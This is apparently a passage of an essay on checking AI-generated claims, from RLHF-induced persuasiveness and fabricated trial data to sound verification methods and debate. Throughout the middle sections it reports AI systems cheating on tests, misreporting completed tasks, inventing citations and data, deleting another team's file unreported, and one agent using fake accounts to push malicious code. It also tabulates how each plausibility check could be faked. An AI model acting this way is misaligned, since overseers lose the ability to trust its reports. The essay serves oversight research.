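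A system's outputs can come to seem plausible through deception, training or selection, and only deception requires anything like an intention. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to make highly rated outputs more likely. If reviewers rate a convincing mistake as highly as a correct answer, training favours both, even if the model can't tell them apart. Selection can work without any training. A program that strung claims together at random would seem persuasive if its user showed people only the most persuasive claim in every thousand.

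### Picking the most convincing of many candidates

In the earlier example, each of the regulator's four independent checks passes 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones. A false claim has a 2.6% chance (0.4⁴) of passing all four. If a claim has a 10% chance of being true before the checks, passing all four raises that to 74%.

Now suppose that the system drafts many versions of its claim. It varies the age groups, the comparison drug and the length of follow-up, and submits a version that passes all four checks if it finds one. If the claim is false and there are n versions, the chance that at least one passes is

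1 − (1 − 0.4⁴)ⁿ

If a system can try 100 versions of a false claim, the chance that at least one passes all four checks is 93%. Extra tries also help true claims. A single version of a true claim passes all four checks 66% of the time, so a system with several tries will almost always get one through.

| Versions drafted | False claims that pass | True claims that pass | Chance that a passing claim is true |
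|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 66% | 74% |
| 5 | 12% | over 99% | 48% |
| 10 | 23% | over 99% | 33% |
| 30 | 54% | over 99% | 17% |
| 100 | 93% | over 99% | 11% |

The regulator sees four passes in every row. With 100 versions, they raise the probability from 10% only to about 11%.

Adding checks helps, but each independent check multiplies the number of versions the system needs by only 2.5. With ten independent checks, the system would need nearly 25,000 versions to have the same 93% chance of getting one past them all. Software might produce that many, though no human team would. If every check passes the same false claims, 40% of false claims pass all of them, and five versions are enough for a 92% chance.

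These figures assume that the versions pass or fail independently and that the system can run the checks, or a good imitation of them, before it submits anything. A hundred variations on one analysis of the same records share most of their faults, so they amount to fewer than 100 independent tries. If the regulator knew how many versions the system had tried, it would know roughly which row of the table applied. It could make the first row apply by requiring the system to commit to one analysis before seeing the records.

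Mathematicians do something similar to drafting many versions when they have an AI model revise a proof until AI reviewers stop objecting. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a manuscript on a conjecture that Joel Kamnitzer posed in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it, but a proof-checking system called OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the repaired proof. The three clean reviews were weak evidence that the proof was correct because OpenAI made both the reviewers and the model that wrote it, so the reviewers may have been prone to the same mistakes.

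### Training on human approval

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes models more accurate or only more convincing.

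In one task, a small language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of whom worked as teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could write and run their own tests.

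For the reading task, the researchers tried two training signals. One imitated people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other imitated the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly written a couple of simple tests. Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

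| Task and training signal | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. At the false pass rates in the first row, an evaluator's approval could multiply the odds that an answer was right by at most 2.4 before training and 1.5 afterwards. With that training signal, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers, more than the 50% expected from random guessing.

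The students judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so the evaluators had not become careless. But the outputs had changed in ways that defeated their usual checks. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which gave the error away. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more believable. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests. Its wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training usually failed the first. The model had never seen the students' tests, so it must have become better at passing the kind of test people write.

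Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code, but it did little better than chance on the approval-trained model. A method that catches deliberately trained deception may therefore miss tailoring that nobody intended.

The models in this experiment were small even for 2024, and the evaluators were non-specialists with little time. Experts with a full day might have caught many more of the errors. But current models can write far more sophisticated arguments, including on subjects where few experts are available to read them.

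### Convincing proofs

More recent evidence comes from mathematics, where specialists can usually tell whether an argument is valid if they read it closely enough. *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes a problem in which models had to prove a theorem about connecting the points of a network with the smallest total weight. Part of the theorem was false. Several models invented properties of networks that made the proof work instead of finding a counterexample. GPT-5 Pro identified the statement as false, but then offered a proof of a different statement that was also false.

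Models also invent sources. *QED* (2026) reports that a high percentage of the citations in research-level proofs by Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.5 were faulty when no separate program checked them. Some cited theorems that did not exist, and others cited real papers that did not contain the claim. An invented citation makes a proof look scholarly and also helps it pass a coherence check, because a false step then seems to fit established mathematics.

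Sometimes a specialist's sense of plausibility still catches an error. In *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), a mathematician recounts asking an AI model to help show that two sets of coefficients mirrored each other. The model produced a general statement with a believable proof. The mathematician thought the statement was too good to be true because it could hold only under a condition the model had left out. A careful reading of the proof then turned up a false "fact". A reader who didn't know about the missing condition would have had less reason to check the proof.

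Tailoring can also make specialists less willing to read closely. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who felt less motivated to read an AI-written paper properly because it came from "something who believed that what they are writing is plausible". *Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues more generally that readers can infer that a convincing paper is probably right only while convincing papers are right more often than others, and that generative AI makes convincing papers easy to produce whether or not they are right.

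But a flawed proof can have a true conclusion. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, and that the company's internal review had missed all of these mistakes. The main conclusions held after revision. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI had announced that August, and found no confirmed substantive error remaining in any principal result. So the best current systems can be both convincing and right, at least in a field where other people can reconstruct the argument.

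### Fabricated patients

Invented data are a bigger problem for the regulator than invented arguments, because most of Hill's viewpoints depend on data. Anyone who made up the kidney records could include a tripled risk, a dose-response gradient and dates in the right order.

*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes several tests that forensic statisticians have developed for fabricated data. The GRIM test checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. If 20 patients each have a whole-number score, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 must be wrong. The Carlisle method checks whether the groups in a trial differ at the start by about as much as random assignment would produce. These tests catch people who make up averages, but a program that generates each patient's score and then calculates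 the average will always pass GRIM.

Automated checks can work extremely well on data that nobody has tailored to pass them. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* describes an experiment with genetic measurements from 100 real tumours and 50 fake samples created by three methods. Software trained on how often each digit appeared could tell the real samples from the fake ones almost perfectly, but none of the three methods was designed to imitate the digit frequencies of real data.

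In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) tested whether fabricated data is harder to detect when the model is told which flaws to avoid. They first had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets for fictional trials of treatments for eye diseases. Of 304 forensic tests, 103 (34%) found signs of fabrication, including names that didn't match patients' sex, first visits on weekends, wrong ages, and almost no correlation between measurements that should have been related. The researchers then built a customised version of the model with detailed instructions for avoiding such flaws. In its 12 datasets, only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) found signs of fabrication, and four of the datasets passed as authentic.

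The other eight datasets still failed at least one test, which shows the value of having many tests. There were about 25 per dataset. If each test had an independent 4.6% chance of finding a flaw, about 30% of the datasets would pass them all, close to the four in 12 that did. At the original rate of 34%, almost none would have passed.

In this case the intent came from the researchers, who told the model what to avoid. *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?* had responded to news reports about an earlier fake dataset by arguing that credible ones were much harder to make than the reports implied. The later experiment suggests that much of the difficulty was in knowing which tests to expect. Analysts who devised new tests might still catch the four datasets that passed.

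Forensic tests of this kind also work only on numerical data. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model's Ability*, researchers used ChatGPT to write health science theses and the data to go with them. They found interview data especially easy to invent, and checking digit frequencies can't expose a made-up interview. The numerical dataset ChatGPT produced looked internally consistent, though closer inspection showed some unrealistic distributions.

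People fabricated trials long before chatbots could help. Editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined individual patients' data from 153 trials submitted between 2017 and 2020, and found false data in 44% of them. AI makes fabrication easier and lets someone with no statistical training produce data that pass standard tests.

### Agents that cheat

AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, can tailor their work to whatever measures success. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives more of the rates and describes the scenarios.

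| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table could easily be chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, so making models more capable doesn't inevitably lead to this kind of tailoring.

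In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Anyone who checked only the amount of free space would have recorded a success. The table gives the rate of such behaviour, but this is not a false pass rate because it doesn't measure how often a reviewer would have noticed.

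Rates also depend on the task. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 in the institute's cybersecurity tests, and says most models would not admit to wrongdoing when asked. Low rates may also partly reflect models behaving well because they think they are being observed. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested, as the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) discusses.

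Some incidents are hard to describe without calling them deception. In July 2026, during another test by the AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. The fake accounts are the most worrying part for an overseer, because the agent used them to create what looked like independent support. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agents both overstepped their task and engaged in some deception. A catalogue of known incidents can't show how common such incidents are, and the most successful deceptions would be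 missing from it.

### Do the remaining errors end up where reviewers miss them?

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that tailoring could make AI-written research dangerously misleading even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. They discuss plans to have AI agents study whether the next generation of AI is safe. Much of that work has no clear standard of success, and people make systematic errors when judging it. They argue that training on human approval will concentrate the agents' errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

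Suppose, for example, that an agent's reports contain 100 errors. Eighty are of a kind that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 20 are of a kind they catch 10% of the time, so they catch 74 errors and miss 26. Training then removes nine-tenths of the first kind and none of the second, which leaves 28 errors. Reviewers catch about nine of these and miss about 19. If they still believe that they catch 74% of errors, they will estimate that they have missed only about three.

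In this example, though, fewer errors get through than before, so the reports have improved even though the reviewers have become overconfident. Tailoring makes the reports worse only if training, besides removing the obvious mistakes, makes some of the remaining ones harder to see, or if the agents produce so much more work that more errors get through in total.

The experiment by Wen and colleagues is direct evidence that training can make mistakes harder to spot. They calculated false approval rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rates can't have risen because training removed the errors that were easy to spot. The wrong outputs had become more convincing, and because accuracy barely improved, people approved more of them in total.

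The other evidence Bowkis and colleagues cite is less direct. When developers gave Claude Opus 4.7 impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models make errors of the relevant kind, but Bowkis and colleagues concede that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. The mistakes in OpenAI's eleven preprints can't settle the question either, because any mistake that remains after a review is one the reviewers missed, which is equally true of papers by people.

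Bowkis and colleagues also assume that human approval shapes AI research more than it shapes human research. That seems likely for a model trained largely on such approval. But scientists also need to convince referees and funders, and they publish less if they fail. Nobody appears to have compared the two pressures. The assumption is also weaker for models that learn mainly from tasks with a checkable result, such as code that must run. Bowkis and colleagues mostly exempt such tasks from their argument, which may be why the audit of OpenAI's mathematical results looks so much better than the argument would suggest for research in general.

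Their strongest premise may be that later correction can't be relied on. In most sciences, other researchers eventually find and fix mistakes. If a company wrongly concludes that a powerful AI system is safe and deploys it, the correction may come too late. The kidney claim is an intermediate case, because patients' records will eventually show whether a warning was justified, but some patients will have been harmed by then.

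Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing the argument with questions that only specialists can judge. Non-specialists would act as overseers, and the specialists' answers would show which errors the overseers had missed. Researchers could then compare AI-written work with human work of the same overall accuracy.

### What each check costs to fake

A system can easily fake a check whose result depends on text it writes, but not one whose result depends on events it can't influence. Most of Hill's viewpoints can be either kind of check, depending on who carries it out.

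| Check | How a system could fake a pass | What would make this costly |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Write a believable pathway | A laboratory tests each step |
| Analogy | Name a similar drug that does harm kidneys | Staff ask how many similar drugs don't |
| Coherence | Agree with what the reader already believes | Readers with opposing views look up every source |
| Strength | Report a large ratio | Staff count the cases themselves |
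| Temporality | Choose a convenient date for the start of the disease | Staff define the start before seeing results |
| Dose-response | Choose dose groups that produce a gradient | Staff choose the groups in advance |
| Specificity | Offer control outcomes that it knows will show nothing | Staff choose the controls after the system has committed to its claim |
| Replication | Point to other AI systems that agree | Independent investigators use records the system has never had |
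| Experiment | Invent or alter the results | People independent of the system run the trial |

An account of the mechanism behind a claim is probably the easiest to fake, since language models can write one for almost any claim. An explanation of how the system reached its conclusion can mislead in the same way. Matching the reader's beliefs is only slightly harder, because a model's training data includes a great deal about what doctors believe. This tailoring is also hard to notice, because people tend to look for faults in claims that surprise them rather than in claims that confirm their views.

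Strength, temporality and dose-response are checked by counting real patients, which stops the system from inventing results but not from selecting them. It could try several definitions of kidney disease and report the one that gives the smoothest dose-response gradient. Staff who repeated the analysis with the same definition and records would find the same gradient. To guard against this, they would need to choose the definition themselves or use other records.

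Agreement among AI agents is a poor substitute for replication, especially if the agents can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Among those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents cheated. If ten agents submit the same result, they may therefore all have copied the same cheat.

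Independent replication and new experiments are much harder to fake because the system would have to influence other investigators, their records or the patients. They also take the overseer more effort, but one such check can be more informative than several that the system could prepare for. When the system selects from 100 versions, passing four checks multiplies the odds that its claim is true by only 1.08. Passing a fifth check with the usual rates, which the system could not prepare for, would multiply the odds by 2.25 and raise the probability from about 11% to 21%. If the fifth check were instead a replication that passed 90% of true claims and only 5% of false ones, passing it would raise the probability to about 68%.

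### When the truth is the easiest way to pass

An optimist could reply that telling the truth is often the easiest way to pass many varied checks. A system would need separate luck or work to get a false claim past each check, whereas a true claim tends to pass them all for the same reason. If so, rewarding systems for passing would mostly make them more accurate.

The reply depends on what true and false claims cost to produce. Suppose a true claim costs T and a false one F, and the system keeps producing claims until one passes k independent checks with the regulator's usual rates. The average cost of a pass is T/0.9ᵏ with true claims and F/0.4ᵏ with false ones. The truth is cheaper as long as

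T/F < 2.25ᵏ

With four independent checks, honesty is more efficient for the system as long as a true claim takes less than about 26 times as much computing time as a false one. With ten, the limit rises to about 3,300 times. If the checks always err together, the limit stays at 2.25 times however many there are. A sound analysis that takes a day uses 8,640 times as much computing time as an invented one that takes ten seconds, so even ten independent checks would not make honesty more efficient in that case.

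Wen and colleagues found some support for the optimistic view. When they rewarded models for being correct rather than seeming correct, accuracy improved and their remaining errors misled people far less. For programs, the standard of correctness was still a set of checks, since a program had to pass every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests. Rewarding the model for passing only the two simplest tests had produced the misleading programs.

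The checks also have to be more likely to pass true claims than false ones. If reviewers share a mistaken belief, they may reject a true claim and accept a false one. In the 1840s, for example, a system that needed the approval of European doctors would have been more likely to get it by blaming childbed fever on bad air than by blaming the doctors' unwashed hands.

Sometimes the system can't find a true claim that would pass a plausibility check, or there isn't one. On an impossible coding task, a model can pass the tests only by cheating, and the honest response is to report that the task can't be done. Models seldom do this without encouragement. *IMProofBench* (2025) found that models working on research-level mathematics almost never admitted to being stuck and tended to present convincing but incorrect proofs instead.

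Whether a system benefits from bluffing depends partly on how developers score honesty. Suppose a pass earns one point, while an exposed falsehood and an honest "I don't know" both earn nothing. Bluffing then can't lower the system's score. If a single check passes 40% of false claims, bluffing scores worse on average than "I don't know" once the penalty for an exposed falsehood exceeds two-thirds of a point. But if the system can try the check in private first, it can submit only the falsehoods that pass and always avoid the penalty.

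## Which checks hold even against a system that is trying to pass?

Trying a check in private helps a system only if the private result predicts the real one. If the overseer makes random choices after receiving the claim, a false claim that passed a hundred private trials can still fail the real check. Mathematicians have proved that some checks of this kind are sound, meaning that there is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes, no matter who produced the claim or how.

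The limit, or soundness error, is a number ε such that, for every false claim and every strategy for defending it,

chance that the claim passes ≤ ε

The only randomness here is in the checker's own choices. ε limits the chance of a pass for every false claim, including the one most likely to pass, so a system can't raise that chance above ε by tailoring its outputs. Tailoring can raise a false pass rate, though, because that rate is an average over some collection of false claims.

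Suppose a check passes every true claim and has an ε of one in a million. Passing multiplies the odds that a claim is true by at least a million, which would raise the regulator's probability from 10% to more than 99.999%. If the system submitted 100 versions of a false claim, the chance that any of them passed would be at most 0.01%, compared with 93% under the regulator's four plausibility checks.

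### Claims that verify themselves

Some claims can be checked without random choices. RSA-896, a public challenge number, is the 270-digit product of two secret primes. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives the two 135-digit factors, which he found with Claude on 19 September 2026. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, adds that the work used idle graphics processors at Anthropic.

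Any computer can multiply the factors almost instantly, and no false claim can pass that check. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. That match alone is only a plausibility check, because anyone could pick two numbers with suitable endings.

A factor can be checked without knowing how it was found. When Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a factor of RSA-260 earlier that month, he credited "good old paper and pencil", perhaps as a joke. Hall reported in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Lu had apparently not used AI, while kjfriedo credited graphics processors and AI agents in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. One division confirms that Lu's factor is right. But a claim that nobody can factor some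 larger number has no comparable check.

People can also check a formal proof without knowing how it was found. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier steps and a few axioms. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a proof by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space (an infinite-dimensional counterpart of ordinary space) maps some closed subspace into itself, apart from the zero point and the whole space. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace.

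Expert opinion had been unreliable on the invariant subspace problem. According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, two specialists announced a proof of the opposite answer in 2013, but a gap came to light within days and they withdrew it. In 2023 Per Enflo, who had helped settle the question for a wider class of spaces in the 1980s, also published an argument for the opposite answer.

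### What the proof checker leaves open

Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. For this reason, *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) tells mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements, even if an AI model writes the proofs. According to Anthropic's own files, no machine compares the Lean statement with the one in the paper.

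An outside group, Go Check Yourself, did the comparison. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) unfolds every definition in the formal statement and confirms that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces, not the wider class for which mathematicians already knew the answer. The auditors also removed the word "closed" from the statement, which makes it false, and Lean rejected the proof. Like the regulator's shuffled records, this tests whether the check can fail when it should.

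How much a person has to read to check a Lean proof depends on the length of the theorem's statement, not the length of the proof. Anthropic reports that Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks, and that the proof is about 13 million lines long. Nobody could read all of that, but the theorem's statement takes one line, and software confirmed that it matched the statement in Lean's standard library.

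The proof checker can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean accepted. One of Lean's functions for cutting up text returned an empty result under one method of evaluation and a non-empty one under another. These results contradict each other, and a contradiction can be used to prove anything. The Lean team fixed the fault within days. Even before the fix, listing the proof's axioms would have exposed the problem, because the proof relied on an axiom beyond the usual three. The auditors of Claude's counterexample found only the usual three axioms and ran the proof through three separate checkers, which are unlikely to share a fault.

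Not every AI-written proof gets this treatment. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. It notes that in many cases nobody has yet systematically run the tests that AI-generated code requires. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers, none of which had Lean code.

A valid formal proof doesn't show that the written argument accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a true statement about a cubic polynomial, with a proof that factorised the polynomial wrongly, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a correct proof with the right factors. They also found an estimate in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow that requires four extra derivatives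 in the written version and five in the Lean version. They accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem, but a reader who wants to reuse an estimate from the written version still has to check it.

### Freivalds's check

Random choices can make checking far cheaper than doing the work again. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to do this for the product of two matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Suppose an AI system reports that A times B equals C, where each table has n rows and n columns. The checker then:

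1. picks a vector r, a list of n entries, by flipping a coin for each entry to make it 0 or 1
2. multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result
3. multiplies C by r
4. rejects C if the two answers differ

As an example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the system reports 51 instead of 50. There are four equally likely vectors:

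| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

A wrong product of any size passes at most half the time. Let D be C minus the true product. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry d, and the check passes only if D times r is zero in every row. In the row containing d, suppose the checker has flipped every coin except the one that multiplies d. The other terms add up to some number s, so the row's total will be s if the last coin gives 0 and s + d if it gives 1. Those totals differ, so at most one is zero, and the last coin produces it at most half the time.

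With 20 separate random vectors, the chance that a wrong product passes every time is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while 20 rounds of the check take about 60 million.

The system must not have access to the vectors in advance. If it had access to r = (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C and still pass. Testing C on vectors of its own won't help it, because the proof covers every wrong product it might choose.

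### The linearity test

Freivalds's checker has A and B and so can compare the answer with something outside the system. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld asked in 1990 what a checker could learn from a program's answers alone. Their test concerns linear functions, for which

f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y)

In the simplest case, x and y are strings of n bits, f returns a single bit, and addition follows the rule that 1 + 1 = 0. The checker picks x and y at random, asks for f(x), f(y) and f(x + y), and rejects f if f(x) + f(y) does not equal f(x + y).

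Later researchers proved that if f differs from every linear function on at least a fraction δ of its inputs, each round rejects it with probability at least δ. If δ is a tenth, the probability of passing 44 rounds is at most 0.9⁴⁴, or just under 1%. Passing is therefore strong evidence that f is close to some linear function. The consistency tests on forecasts came with no such theorem.

But the test gives no evidence about which linear function it is. For strings of 20 bits there are 2²⁰ linear functions, more than a million, and all of them pass every time, including the one that always outputs 0. To identify the right function, the checker needs correct values from another source, such as the value for each of the 20 strings that contain a single 1. Likewise, if an AI system always mistook the effects of high blood pressure for the effects of the drug, the checker would need to compare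 its answers with something other than its own answers.

Once the checker has established that f is close to a linear function, it can also correct occasional errors. To find the linear function's value at x, it picks a random r and calculates f(x + r) − f(r). If f is wrong on 1% of inputs, this gives the correct value at least 98% of the time, even when f(x) is wrong.

### Programs and provers

The theorem assumes that f is fixed, so its answer to one question can't depend on the others. A chatbot that sees all three questions in one conversation could answer the first two at random and give the sum of those answers as its third, passing every round without computing any function. The overseer can prevent this by asking each question in a separate session, as Potash did with his probability questions, as long as the sessions can't share information.

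Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of checking fixed programs. One of their examples is a program that decides whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. Suppose it outputs that networks G and H are different. The checker secretly flips a coin to choose one of them, shuffles its labels, and runs the program on the shuffled network and G. If G and H differ, a correct program will output "same" exactly when the coin chose G. If they are the same, a shuffled G is indistinguishable from a shuffled H, so the program can match the coin only half the time. Twenty rounds again bring the chance of a false pass below one in a million.

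This check also works when the program adapts its answers, because earlier rounds reveal nothing about the next coin flip. Checks designed to withstand any adaptive strategy are interactive proofs, in which a "prover" tries to convince a checker with much less computing power.

A prover can, for example, convince a checker of the total of a very long sum. In a small case, the sum adds up the values of g(a, b) = 3a + 2ab with a and b each set to 0 or 1. The true total is 0 + 0 + 3 + 5 = 8, but a dishonest prover claims 10. All arithmetic uses remainders after division by 101.

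- The checker asks for a formula in a that gives the sum over b. The truth is 8a, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 8, so the prover sends 10a.
- The checker picks a random number for a, say 7. The prover is now committed to 70, when the true value is 56.
- The checker asks for a formula in b that gives g(7, b). The truth is 21 + 14b, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 56, so the prover sends 28 + 14b, whose values add up to 70.
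- The checker picks a random b, say 4. The prover's formula gives 84, but the checker works out g(7, 4) for itself and gets 77.

The lie can escape detection only if, in one of the rounds, the false formula and the true one agree at the random number. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the chance of this is at most 1 in 101 in each round, and about 2% over both. Replacing 101 with a much larger number makes the chance negligible. A sum with 30 such variables has more than a billion terms, but the checker needs only 30 rounds and one evaluation of g.

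By 1990 computer scientists had extended this technique to every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an impractical amount of time. The prover may still need that much time, so some of these proofs may remain impractical to produce.

### From records to patients

The kidney claim combines a calculation with a conclusion about the world. A sound check can establish that the records, analysed in a stated way, give a risk ratio of 3, but not that the records are accurate or that the two groups of patients were comparable, because no formula defines the right answer to those questions.

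Random sampling can give a similar, though partial, guarantee for claims about the world. Suppose the system submits a list of 6,000 patients on the drug who developed kidney disease. The regulator picks 44 of them at random and looks up their hospital files. If the system invented a tenth of the cases, there is less than a 1% chance that all 44 will check out, however cleverly it chose which ones to invent. This holds only if the system can't alter the hospital files.

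Missing cases are harder to find. Suppose kidney disease affects 3 in 1,000 patients in both groups, but the system hides two-thirds of the cases among patients on the comparison drug. The reported risk ratio would be 3 instead of 1, but only about 1 in 500 comparison patients listed as healthy would have kidney disease. The regulator would have to check about 2,300 of those patients' files for a 99% chance of finding even one hidden case.

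### Debate

Many claims depend entirely on judgment, such as whether a study's comparison group was fair. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems debate such claims in front of a human judge. They hoped it would be harder to defend a lie than to refute one.

In a debate about a calculation, an honest debater that can do the calculation will win against any opponent. Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a million-step calculation. The judge asks both for the intermediate result after step 500,000. If they agree on it, the disagreement arises later, and if not, it has already arisen. About 20 questions like this narrow the dispute to a single step, which the judge can check.

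An argument about the world has no fixed list of steps, so a dishonest debater can choose how to divide it up. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes identified in 2020. Suppose a debater supports a false conclusion with 100 difficult subclaims, one of which is wrong, and neither side can tell which. Even an opponent who knows there is a flaw has only a 1% chance of picking the flawed subclaim. A sound argument with 100 difficult steps could look the same to the judge. If the judge accepts arguments that nobody can fault, the dishonest debater wins, but if the judge rejects them, honest debaters can't use long arguments.

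In prover-estimator debate, one system, the prover, divides the claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true and no longer has to find the flaw. The prover must then choose a subclaim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the two systems divide that dispute in the same way.

In a simplified version of the example, the estimator could give each of the 100 subclaims a 99% chance of being true. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%, so the estimates count against the conclusion without identifying the false subclaim. The prover gains little by arguing that a true subclaim deserves 100% instead of 99%, and pointing out the false one would refute its own argument.

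*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proves that an honest estimator can win against any incorrect argument. An honest prover is guaranteed to win only with a stable argument, which means, roughly, that small errors in the estimated probabilities don't change the conclusion much. The protocol may therefore reject some true claims, but the guarantee against false ones doesn't depend on stability.

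Such guarantees can also depend on how much computing power a dishonest system has. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) defines the soundness error of a debate as a limit that holds for every cheating prover within set bounds on running time and number of queries. The earlier work it builds on allowed unlimited computation. All of these proofs also assume that the judge answers the final small question reliably, which a human judge may not do.

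Experiments with judges have produced mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used questions whose answers the judges could not already have known. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards, so they were still wrong on more than two-fifths of the questions. The study also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so that rise is no evidence of an effect. When weaker AI models acted as judges, debate sometimes raised their accuracy significantly and sometimes lowered it.

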